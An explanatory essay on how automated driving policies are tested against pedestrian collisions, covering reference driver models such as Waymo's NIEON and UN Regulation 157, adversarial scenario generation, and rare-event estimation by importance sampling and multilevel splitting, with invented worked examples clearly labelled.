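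A scenario in which a child appears eight metres ahead is more informative. If the driver reacts in 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 8 m/s travels 2.4 metres before braking and another 4 while braking, so it stops after 6.4 metres. If the driver takes one second to react, the car covers all eight metres before braking and hits the child at 8 m/s. These numbers are invented, but they show that a useful scenario must include a collision that some drivers would avoid and others would not.

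Testers check whether a collision was avoidable by rerunning the scenario with a reference driver model in control of the car and the pedestrian moving as before. If the model avoids the pedestrian, the collision counts against the policy. If the model also hits the pedestrian, testers treat the collision as unavoidable, although they can still compare the impact speeds. The result therefore depends on how fast the model reacts, how hard it brakes and how fast the car is going when the model takes over.

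### The competent and careful driver of UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. One of its standards is what a "competent and careful" human driver could achieve, and an annex gives two mathematical models of such a driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes both.

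The competent and careful driver model uses fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before being able to brake. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² when the gap is too short for comfort and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. Its reaction time is 0.75 seconds, as specified in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

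Neither model can steer, and the annex covers only three situations, all between vehicles: a car cuts in, a car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or a car ahead brakes. Applied unchanged to the van scene, both models would hit the child who steps out 12 metres ahead. From 8 m/s, the competent and careful driver model needs about 15.7 metres to stop, and the Fuzzy Safety Model needs about 13.2 metres even at its hardest braking. A tester who relied on them would therefore excuse every policy that hit the child, even though a car that reacts within half a second can stop in time with firm braking.

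The models may also be unreliable on motorways. Olleja and colleagues tested them on 38 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 study of ordinary drivers, in which another car had cut in abruptly. They removed the driver's braking from each reconstructed event and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. The competent and careful driver model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three events. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than the drivers had, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

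The sample favours the human drivers, because they avoided a crash in all 38 events. It also excludes drivers who were distracted or who steered instead of braking. Still, a model of a competent driver should be able to avoid crashes that ordinary volunteers avoided.

### Waymo's driver with eyes on the conflict

A fixed reaction time is unrealistic because people react faster when the danger is more obvious. In human data discussed in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), drivers responded markedly sooner in the more critical of two scenarios. It is also hard to decide when the reaction time should begin. A pedestrian who drifts towards the kerb, looks at their phone and then steps off gives no single signal to react to. One solution, described in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), is to measure reaction time from the first surprising evidence.

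Waymo built its reference driver on this idea. The model, called NIEON, represents a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Its response time follows a straight line,

response time = a + bR,

where R is the time from the first surprising evidence until the end of that build-up, and a and b come from data on human drivers who were looking at the road. With invented values of a = 0.3 seconds and b = 0.5, a child who bursts out from behind a van in 0.2 seconds gets a response after 0.4 seconds. A pedestrian whose intention becomes clear over two seconds gets one after 1.3 seconds.

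The model then brakes and steers in a way that is also based on human data. Waymo simulates three responses (braking only, swerving left and swerving right) and uses the one with the best outcome. This gives the model an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose a response without knowing how it will turn out.

NIEON is also a demanding standard because nobody is always attentive. In one scenario in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, about a tenth of the human participants collided without noticeably reacting.

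In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes that occurred over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. They studied 16 conflicts in which Waymo's software had to respond to someone else's sudden action. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while the model prevented 10 and removed 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to show that the software is better in general, but the result suggests that the model is a demanding benchmark.

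### How Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing works

Waymo uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready to drive without anyone behind the wheel. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, which covers only conflicts that another road user starts. Different tests cover sensor failures and other faults in the car.

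Engineers begin with defined categories of road users, starting positions, manoeuvres and road features. They list the combinations that could produce a conflict in the planned operational design domain. They then compare the list with national crash databases, studies of ordinary drivers and dashcam recordings to check for missing types of crash. These sources also supply realistic speeds and accelerations.

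When Waymo expanded from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its engineers looked for situations that their existing test scenarios covered poorly. The cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and in San Francisco they were 50 times as likely to pass more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. The engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road or jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

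Most scenarios start as sensor recordings from a closed track, with mannequins where a human participant would be in danger. Engineers can then change the recorded positions or speeds to make the conflict more urgent. They create the other scenarios artificially, for example when the speeds are too high to stage safely. All the final tests run in simulation, with a delay added for each part of the software. The delay is long enough to cover 95% of the running times measured in real cars, so the simulated car doesn't react faster than a real one normally would.

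The engineers run NIEON with several response times to make sure the scenarios distinguish good drivers from bad ones. If its failure rate in a group of scenarios barely changes with response time, they add more scenarios to that group. The scenario with the child at eight metres would be useful here, unlike the one with the child at two metres.

The final set for San Francisco and Phoenix had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues sorted them into 35 safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. The software had to do at least as well as the NIEON model in every group, across all the vehicle scenarios, and across all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. Good results with vehicles therefore couldn't make up for poor results with pedestrians, but within a group the software could do worse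 than NIEON in some scenarios if it did better in others.

Waymo also uses a smaller value of a for pedestrians and cyclists, so the model reacts sooner and the standard is stricter. The paper doesn't give the values, so outsiders can't tell how much stricter it is.

### How injury risk enters the comparison

Waymo compares the number of collisions the software and the model each have, leaving out those in which the car was already stationary or something hit it from behind or from the side. It also compares the number of serious injury events, meaning collisions whose estimated risk of serious injury exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 5% for collisions between vehicles, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues chose the lower threshold for children because their injury risk curves don't account for age, and a child is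 more likely to be hit by the lower part of the car's front.

The American curve interpolated earlier reaches the 10% threshold for an adult pedestrian at about 26 km/h. It is above the 1.5% threshold for a child at any speed, so every collision with a child would count. The curve isn't reliable at very low speeds and Waymo uses different ones, but the lower threshold clearly includes collisions with children that would not count if the pedestrian were an adult.

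Counting events above a threshold loses information about the worst collisions. If a software update raised the impact speed with adult pedestrians from 35 to 50 km/h, the number of serious injury events would stay the same, even though the interpolated risk would rise from 18% to 40%. Adding up the estimated risks, as Scanlon and colleagues did for the fatal crashes, would show the change.

### What Waymo has published

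The software met the standard for both collisions and serious injuries. But Kusano and colleagues don't report the number of collisions in any of the 35 groups, so readers can't tell whether the software easily beat the model near pedestrians or only just matched it.

Engineers also checked whether the test set was complete. Before the launch, human test drivers had sometimes taken over from the software, and the engineers simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. Of 419 simulated collisions in which the software was responding to someone else, 106 (25%) had no counterpart in the test set. The engineers added scenarios for them, but finding so many omissions after years of development suggests that other kinds of conflict were still missing.

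Later publications add little to these results. The engineering society SAE scheduled the study by Scanlon and colleagues for publication in April 2026, with the same 16 conflicts and percentages. Waymo also cited a comparison with an attentive driver after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica. The company does not appear to have published collision counts by safety group for this or any later software release.

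### Generating collisions that count against the policy

Waymo uses a fixed set of scenarios so that it can compare one release with the next. A search program produces new scenarios for each policy, and many of the collisions it finds may be unavoidable, so some researchers have tried to make the search favour avoidable ones.

In an early attempt, *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021), Liu, Mu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train up to three simulated cars to make a fourth, the tested car, crash. Under their hazard arbitration reward, the attackers gain 10 points when the tested car has a collision, but lose 10.5 whenever they change lanes or accelerate or brake too sharply. A single aggressive move therefore loses more points than a crash earns, so the attackers have to lure the tested car into a mistake. In one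 case, two attackers boxed in the tested car, which crashed while trying to overtake between them.

With three attackers on a simulated highway, the tested car crashed in 73% of runs when it used a classical planning method. With two policies trained by reinforcement learning, it crashed in 58% and 4% of runs. Liu and colleagues blame the tested car for these crashes, but they didn't check whether a competent driver would have avoided them. Restricting the attacker's behavior isn't enough to ensure that a collision is avoidable. A child may walk out from behind a van at a steady pace, without any abrupt movement, and still leave the driver no way to avoid a collision.

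CARS, a method by Xiao and colleagues, adds a reference driver to decide which collisions count against the tested planner. At every step, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles on features such as distance, speed and direction, and picks the one most likely to create a conflict. A diffusion model, further trained by reinforcement learning to approach the tested car and collide with it, generates that vehicle's movements. The researchers then replay each collision with the attacking vehicle's path unchanged and the reference driver braking the tested car. If the reference driver avoids the collision, it counts against the planner.

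The main reference was the Fuzzy Safety Model. The check was repeated with a Japanese version of the competent and careful driver model and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances. The table shows the percentage of collisions that each reference avoided.

| Generator and traffic | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
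| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT, city streets | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

On city streets, all three references avoided 73.8% of the 408 collisions that CARS generated, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. They disagreed on the remaining 24%, so whether the planner is to blame for those collisions depends on which reference is used. SafeSim's figure is much less certain than the others because it is based on only about 29 collisions.

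STRIVE's 7.3% is far lower than the 86.8% of STRIVE's collisions that Rempe and colleagues had earlier found a car could have avoided, but the two studies tested different planners and defined "avoidable" differently. Rempe and colleagues searched for any path that would have avoided the crash, including a swerve that began before the danger was visible. The Fuzzy Safety Model can only brake, and only after a delay. A percentage of avoidable collisions is hard to interpret unless the researchers also state what the reference driver knows and can do.

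Xiao and colleagues say CARS optimises partly for attribution, but their published reward has no term for whether the reference driver would avoid the collision. The attacker earns reward for closing in and colliding. The high rates probably come from gentler attacks. The attacker's peak acceleration averaged 2.3 m/s² with CARS and 6.1 m/s² with STRIVE.

The replay may also make some unavoidable collisions look avoidable. At each moment, the replayed car's speed is its speed in the original run minus the total speed reduction from the reference driver's added braking. If the planner was already braking at 5 m/s² and the reference driver adds 6 m/s², the car slows at 11 m/s², which is more than most tyres allow. Xiao and colleagues call 88.7% a lower bound on the share of avoidable collisions because a driver who could also steer might avoid more, but it is a lower bound only if the replayed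 braking is physically possible.

CARS covers only vehicles. Xiao and colleagues say that pedestrians would need their own limits on movement and rules of responsibility. The rules may be harder to write, because a careful driver is expected to allow for a child's mistakes more than for another driver's.

### Caution before the child appears

Waymo's model takes over the car at the speed the tested software had chosen. The main objection is that this rewards fast reactions and does not account for earlier caution. In a variation of the invented example, the child again appears eight metres ahead and the car brakes at 8 m/s², but some drivers have already slowed to 5 m/s beside the parked van.

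| Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0.3 s | 6.4 m | Stops in time |
| 8 m/s | 1 s | 12 m | Hits the child at 8 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 0.3 s | 3.1 m | Stops in time |
| 5 m/s | 1 s | 6.6 m | Stops in time |

Suppose the reference driver takes one second to react to a child in the road. A policy that drives at 8 m/s and reacts in 0.3 seconds stops in time, while the reference hits the child from the same speed, so the policy does better than the reference. A policy that slows to 5 m/s and reacts in one second also stops in time, but so does the reference, because it now starts from 5 m/s. The comparison gives the second policy no credit for slowing down, although the child is just as safe.

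The more serious problem arises when a policy drives at 8 m/s and takes a second to react. It hits the child at full speed, but the reference does too, so testers classify the collision as unavoidable. Ordinary caution would have prevented it, because a driver with equally slow reactions would have stopped if they had approached the van at 5.8 m/s or less.

Kusano and colleagues reported a similar case in Waymo's own tests. In a group of scenarios where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Compared with the NIEON model, the new release had only one more collision than before, because the car's changed behaviour also changed when the model began to react. The engineers considered the new behaviour more cautious,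 and since the release still met the standard, they did no further tests. They may have been right, but the comparison with NIEON was unlikely to reveal a problem if they were wrong.

The CARS replay has the same limitation, since its reference driver starts from the planner's speed. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, that scenario tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a comprehensive way to assess good driving. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as being aware of risk in good time and "competent" as driving well in critical situations. By those definitions, a comparison that begins when the conflict begins tests competence but not care.

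Waymo's researchers reply that they deliberately separate what Scanlon and colleagues call conflict avoidance, which is keeping out of danger, for example by slowing down where something blocks the view, from collision avoidance, which is the emergency response. If the reference driver chose its own speed, a single result would mix both abilities, and a low speed could hide a slow reaction. An engineer needs to know about a slow reaction because the policy that slows to 5 m/s but takes a second to react would still hit a child who runs out where no parked van has prompted it to slow down.

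They also point out that other tests cover how the software drives before a collision is imminent. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents Collision Avoidance Testing as one of several programmes. In simulated deployments, another of these programmes, new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic and chooses its own speed throughout. In an earlier study of the Chandler crashes, Scanlon and colleagues replaced the human driver with Waymo's software, which avoided 82% of the collisions that someone else had started. That result included any benefit from slowing down early.

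This is a good reason to keep the emergency test, but a collision isn't necessarily unavoidable just because the reference driver also hits the child from the policy's speed. Testers could run the reference driver twice, once from the policy's speed and once from the speed a careful driver would have chosen. If the reference driver avoids the child only in the second run, the policy approached too fast. If it avoids the child in both runs, the policy responded badly once the child was visible.

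Someone would have to decide how slowly a careful driver passes a parked van. A car with a one-second reaction time would have to pass every van at 1.8 m/s, or about 6.5 km/h, to stop for a child two metres ahead, and few people would accept that speed on every street with parked cars. The program that Luo and colleagues used to demonstrate correct driving slows to 4 m/s beside a parked vehicle, which is slow enough to stop within five metres with the same reaction time. A standard of this kind would still excuse a policy for hitting the child at two metres, but would no longer excuse it for hitting the child at eight metres.

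## Estimating the probability of hitting a pedestrian

After excluding the unavoidable collisions, a company has a list of scenarios in which its policy hits a pedestrian it should have avoided. The list alone doesn't measure risk, because one scenario may occur somewhere in the fleet every day and another once in ten years, and a collision at 50 km/h does far more harm than one at 20 km/h.

### Severity-weighted risk

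To turn the list into a risk, testers multiply three numbers for each scenario and add up the results:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢhᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per mile in the operational design domain, cᵢ is the probability that the policy then hits the pedestrian, and hᵢ is the average probability of a serious injury in those collisions, taken from an injury risk curve. In the table, the frequencies, collision shares and speeds are invented, and the injury risks come from the American curve for cars.

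| Scenario | Occurrences per million miles | Share ending in collision | Impact speed | Risk of serious injury | Serious injuries per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs out late from behind a van | 10 | 50% | 30 km/h | 13% | 650 |
| Adult steps off the kerb in front of a slow car | 1,000 | 0.1% | 24 km/h | 9% | 90 |
| Adult crosses a fast road at night | 0.1 | 100% | 50 km/h | 40% | 40 |

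An engineer with time to correct one fault should start with the van scene. A ranking by hit rate would put the night scenario first, because the policy always fails there, but that scenario contributes only 40 of the 780 serious injuries per billion miles.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies the same idea in reverse. It sets a budget for each hazardous scenario, the most risk that the scenario may contribute, and compares the estimated risk with that budget. The first estimate typically exceeds the budget, so engineers trace the risk to its sources, change the system and estimate again.

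The frequencies are the hardest part to obtain, and some researchers try to do without them. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous, such as those where the time to collision falls below one second. The paper argues that this share ranks highly automated vehicles in about the same order as their crash rates would. Even if that is true, the share can't be converted into collisions per mile, which a release decision requires. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

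### How many miles a road test would need

Counting collisions on real roads would avoid the need for scenario frequencies. Suppose a policy has a probability p of killing a pedestrian in any given mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a fleet drives n miles without killing a pedestrian, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate of pedestrian deaths is at most 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

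*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects that drivers in the United States killed 6,732 pedestrians in 2025 while driving 3,311 billion miles, a rate of 2.03 deaths per billion miles. To show that a policy is no worse, a company would have to test it for about 1.48 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. If one death occurred, the company would have to test it for about 2.3 billion miles.

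The mileage argument comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They used the rate for road deaths of all kinds, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be enough. That rate is still current, since Streetsblog USA's *The financial costs of the pedestrian death crisis are still stratospheric* (2026) quotes a federal figure of 1.10 for 2025. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and would need 67 years for the same test on pedestrian deaths alone.

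These figures assume a fleet that kills nobody. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to measure a death rate to within 20%. At the current pedestrian death rate, observing that many would take 47 billion miles of driving. The 100 cars would need more than 2,000 years to drive that far, and no company could ethically run such a test anyway.

Counting all pedestrian crashes, not just fatal ones, reduces the number of test miles needed. According to Jackson and colleagues, 10.1% of American pedestrian crashes in 2024 were fatal, which implies about 22 crashes per billion miles. The rule of three then requires about 140 million miles without a pedestrian crash. A large fleet could drive that far, but doing so would expose the public to the policy being tested.

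A national average is also a poor standard for a robotaxi in a city centre, where it meets far more pedestrians per mile than a car on a rural motorway. Jackson and colleagues point out that the United States has no good national data on how far people walk, so nobody can calculate a national death rate per mile walked.

The calculation treats all miles as equivalent. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, agrees with the safety researcher Philip Koopman that this assumption is normally wrong, because the software and conditions change. The writer still finds the calculation useful for exposing exaggerated claims, but prefers to ask how much road driving adds to a company's existing evidence.

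For example, suppose that before road testing, engineers are 90% confident that their policy matches the human rate of 2.03 pedestrian deaths per billion miles, and they think its rate is otherwise ten times higher. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 98%. If the alternative rate is only twice the human rate, their confidence rises to just 92%. Prior evidence can therefore save many miles of road testing, but the engineers need good reasons for the 90%.

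### The error of plain simulation

In a simulator, testers can repeat dangerous moments without endangering anyone. The simplest method draws scenarios at random, as often as they occur on the road, and counts the collisions. If p is now the probability of a collision per run and N is the number of runs, the estimate has a relative standard error of

ε = √((1 − p)/(Np)),

so testers need about N = 1/(pε²) runs. The rarer the collision, the more runs they need for the same relative error.

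Suppose a child steps out late in one of every 100,000 passes of a parked van, and the policy hits the child in half of those cases. The collision rate is then 5 per million passes. To estimate it with a relative error of 5.5%, testers need about 67 million simulated passes. At 20 seconds per run, that would take one computer 42 years.

This invented policy is also much worse than a human driver. If the car passes one such van per mile, it hits 5,000 children per billion miles, while human drivers have 22 pedestrian crashes of all kinds over the same distance. Estimating a rate as low as 22 per billion with the same relative error would take about 15 billion runs.

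### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road, c(x) the probability that the policy has a collision in it, and q(x) the probability with which the testers draw it. The collision rate μ is

μ = Σ c(x)p(x) = Σ [c(x)p(x)/q(x)] q(x).

The second sum is the average of c(x)p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. Testers can therefore draw N scenarios from q and calculate

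estimate = (1/N) Σ wᵢIᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where Iᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Replacing Iᵢ with the injury risk at the impact speed gives the severity-weighted risk directly. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, state the condition for this to work: q(x) must be above zero for every scenario in which a collision is possible.

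In the van example, testers could include a late step-out in half of 1,000 runs, instead of in one run in 100,000. Each late step-out then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. About 250 runs should end in a collision, so the expected estimate is 250 × 0.00002/1,000 = 0.000005, which is the correct rate. Since a quarter of all runs end in a collision, the relative error is √(0.75/(1,000 × 0.25)), or about 5.5%. The computer needs less than six hours instead of 42 years.

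The ideal q contains only collisions, each in proportion to how often it occurs. Every run would then have weight μ, so a single run would give the exact answer. But testers can't construct this q without already knowing μ, so in practice they use methods that approximate q.

### Learning which scenarios to draw

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including a neural network that steers from camera images. The tested car drove among five other cars on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of motorway. The scenario had about 500 variables, including 404 network weights that determined how the other drivers behaved. The study estimated how often the time to collision fell below a very low threshold.

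They chose q by the cross-entropy method. The program draws several thousand scenarios from the current q, picks the most dangerous 1%, and adjusts q so that similar scenarios become more likely. It repeats this until q produces many dangerous scenarios. In scenarios drawn from the learned q, the other cars were positioned so that they boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it were 20% faster.

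Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, but that ratio overstates the saving because it leaves out the runs used to learn q. For the rarest event with a LiDAR-based policy, 100,000 importance-sampled runs gave a rate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, while 100,000 plain runs gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14.1. Learning q had taken another 500,000 runs. By the error formula, 600,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of about 5.8 per million. The camera-based policy needed only 20,000 runs for learning, and there importance sampling did better than plain simulation even with those runs included.

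Much larger savings require a way to handle long scenarios. If a simulated child makes a new decision every tenth of a second, a ten-second run has 100 decisions, and its weight is the product of 100 ratios. That product is almost 14,000 if each ratio is 1.1, and about 0.00003 if each is 0.9. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) limits this problem by leaving most behaviour unchanged. The surrounding vehicles drive normally until a crash is possible. A neural network then sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Only the choices made at these moments affect the weight.

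The researchers trained the network with reinforcement learning, but the ordinary method failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning removes these moments and connects the critical ones, so the network learns only from critical moments. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The reward penalises crashes that have large weights, so the network learns to reduce the variance of the estimate, not just to cause crashes.

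A testing environment with more crashes can give a worse estimate. In one version, Feng and colleagues collected the training data with the same dangerous behaviour that the network was learning. The crash rate rose during training, but the weighted estimate was too low. They avoided this by using a separate, fixed behaviour to collect the data.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in one of every 312 runs under the new method, compared with one in 6.3 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. To reach the chosen precision, plain simulation needed 190 million tests, while the new method needed about 91,000, which is 2,100 times fewer, not counting training. For a second driving model, tested in the same environment without retraining the network, the new method needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than plain simulation.

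All the other road users in these two experiments were vehicles. A pedestrian version could leave most people walking normally and change one child's decision when the car is about two seconds away. This would require a good estimate of how likely a real child is to make that decision, since the weight depends on it.

Testers can further reduce the number of tests by adjusting each result using other quantities whose averages they already know, as in the 2022 paper on sparse control variates. For example, the adjustment corrects for a batch that happens to contain too many easy scenarios. In overtaking scenarios, this method cut the number of tests by a further factor of about 30.

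The most rigorous recent evaluation of importance sampling, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), covers AI agents in general. Its method estimates how often a model's own random choices lead to a rare outcome by changing the model's weights until the outcome becomes common, then correcting for the change. The researchers tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and compared each result with an independent estimate of the probability. A similar method could help test driving policies that choose their paths partly at random and might hit a child in only one of thousands of runs of the same scenario. Driving studies would benefit from equally thorough checks against independent estimates.

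*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes such a check on a small scale, using a simplified model of one car following another. The program first learns where the failures lie. After that, using 100 times as many runs cuts its error almost 100-fold, compared with 10-fold for plain sampling. But the true failure probability was 0.845%, which is not very rare, and the model was much simpler than a street with pedestrians.

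### Failures outside the expected region

The 1,000 runs in the van example include about 500 ordinary passes, in which no child steps out late. Ordinary passes make up 99.999% of real passes, so each has a weight of 0.99999/0.5, or about 2. If the policy hits a pedestrian in one of them, the estimated rate rises by 2/1,000 = 0.002, from 5 in a million to about 2,000 in a million.

Such a collision may be the most important result of the test, so testers should investigate it rather than dismiss it as a glitch. They should also simulate many more ordinary passes, because one collision isn't enough to estimate the rate precisely.

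A test in which no such collision appears is more dangerous. Suppose the policy also hits a pedestrian in one of every 100,000 ordinary passes, perhaps because it overlooks dark coats. The true rate is then 15 in a million, three times the expected figure. But 500 ordinary runs have only a 0.5% chance of including one of these collisions. In the other 99.5% of tests, the testers get an estimate of about 5 in a million with a reported error of about 5.5%, and they can't tell from the result that the estimate is wrong.

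Importance sampling is still unbiased in this example. The rare test that includes the extra collision gives an estimate that is far too high, which balances the many estimates that are too low. Being unbiased doesn't help a company that runs the test only once, because its estimate will probably be too low.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate even in a very simple case. Suppose a pedestrian's timing is normally distributed, and the policy fails if the pedestrian is at least four standard deviations late or three early. Testers who know only about the late pedestrians centre their sampling on four standard deviations late, so they practically never draw one who is three standard deviations early. Their estimate settles at 32 in a million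 with a small reported error, while the true rate is about 1,380 in a million.

Testers can limit this danger by using the rule of three to decide how many ordinary passes to run. Five hundred ordinary passes without a collision only show that the collision rate in such passes is below 0.6%. To lower that bound to 5 in a million, testers need 600,000 ordinary passes without a collision. That is about 110 times fewer runs than plain simulation needs, but 600 times more than the original test used. The apparent reduction from 67 million runs to 1,000 therefore relied on already knowing that ordinary passes were safe.

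### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't require testers to know in advance which scenarios are dangerous. It reaches a rare collision through a series of less rare events. Let F₁ be all runs in which the gap between car and pedestrian falls below a generous threshold, F₂ those in which it falls below a smaller one, and so on until F_L, the collisions. Each set contains the next, so

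P(collision) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_{L−1}).

The program first simulates ordinary passes and keeps the 10% with the smallest gaps. The largest gap in this group becomes the threshold. The program then makes slightly altered copies of these passes, for example with a different starting time or running speed, and keeps the copies that stay below the threshold and are likely enough under the pedestrian model. It selects the closest 10% of this new group and repeats the process until the car and the pedestrian touch.

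*SCARCE* (2026) explains why this is efficient. If each level keeps a tenth of the runs, the number of levels grows with log(1/p), while the number of runs needed in plain simulation grows with 1/p. A collision that is ten times rarer therefore needs only one more level instead of ten times as many runs. The last level must be a collision, not just a small gap, or the testers will have estimated the probability of a near miss.

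For the van example, five levels of one tenth and a last level of one half give 0.1⁵ × 0.5 = 5 in a million. If all runs within a level were independent, the relative error would be

ε = √((5 × 9 + 1)/N),

where N is the number of runs per level. An error of 5.5% then takes about 15,300 runs per level, or 92,000 in total. That is 92 times as many as in the importance-sampling test, but the testers didn't have to know that late step-outs were the problem. In practice the error is larger, because altered copies of the same run resemble one another.

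*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) compares splitting with plain simulation on a lane-change problem. Plain simulation found no collisions and so gave a probability of zero, while a splitting method gave an estimate on the order of one in ten million. The report treats this as evidence of precision. A nonzero estimate is more useful, but testers would need a reference value to know whether it is accurate.

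Splitting can also miss a whole group of failures, because the samples can get trapped in one region when failures occur in several, as Kanjilal and Bect (2026) describe in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*. If most of the early near misses involve children behind vans, the program keeps copying those scenes and may lose the few with a pedestrian in a dark coat. They choose the intermediate levels so that samples survive in several directions, and demonstrate this on numerical examples.

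The probability of a sudden failure is even harder to estimate, because the method relies on near misses that lead gradually to collisions. If a policy brakes early for every child it detects but doesn't detect children in one particular costume, the smallest gaps between car and child won't help identify the costume as the problem.

Companies appear to use these methods already. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports on discussions of published test methods with people who test driving systems in industry. They said they used techniques similar to subset simulation, but found them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables.

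### Certified upper bounds

Missing a group of failures makes an estimate of the collision rate too low, so Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the rate instead. Their method runs a batch of scenarios and trains a neural network to separate the collisions from the safe runs. It then shrinks the region labelled safe until every scenario in it is milder, in every variable, than some simulated scenario that ended safely. All other scenarios count as possible collisions, even if the policy would avoid them.

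The method next finds the most likely scenario in each part of the possible-collision region, draws samples around these scenarios, and weights them as before. The result estimates the probability of a region that contains every collision, so on average it can't be lower than the collision rate. The certificate limits the chance that the estimate falls more than a chosen percentage below the true rate. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

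The certificate assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if the policy fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is more extreme in all variables. Pedestrian scenarios can violate this assumption. A child who runs faster may clear the lane before the car arrives, so raising the child's speed can turn a collision into a safe pass. A learned policy can also hit a child at eight metres but stop for one at six, even though the shorter distance leaves less room to brake. In both cases the region labelled safe could contain collisions, and the certificate would no longer hold.

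A certified bound would therefore be most useful for a narrow question with few variables, where testers can check its assumption on a grid. For a whole city, an uncertified bound based on many ordinary passes is more credible than a certified bound whose assumption is probably false.

### What the estimates assume about people, simulators and software

The 5.5% error in the van example covers only the random choice of runs. If children step out late once in 20,000 passes instead of once in 100,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate, and testers can't discover this by adding runs or improving the weights. To measure the frequency of late step-outs to within 20%, they would need to record about 96 of them, which would take about 9.6 million passes at a rate of one per 100,000. Existing fleets can make these recordings, and most late step-outs end without a collision when an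 attentive person is driving.

Recordings of human driving are not enough on their own, because pedestrians react to the car. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their traffic data do not show how people respond to automated vehicles. If a policy slows down earlier than human drivers do, more pedestrians may step out in front of the car.

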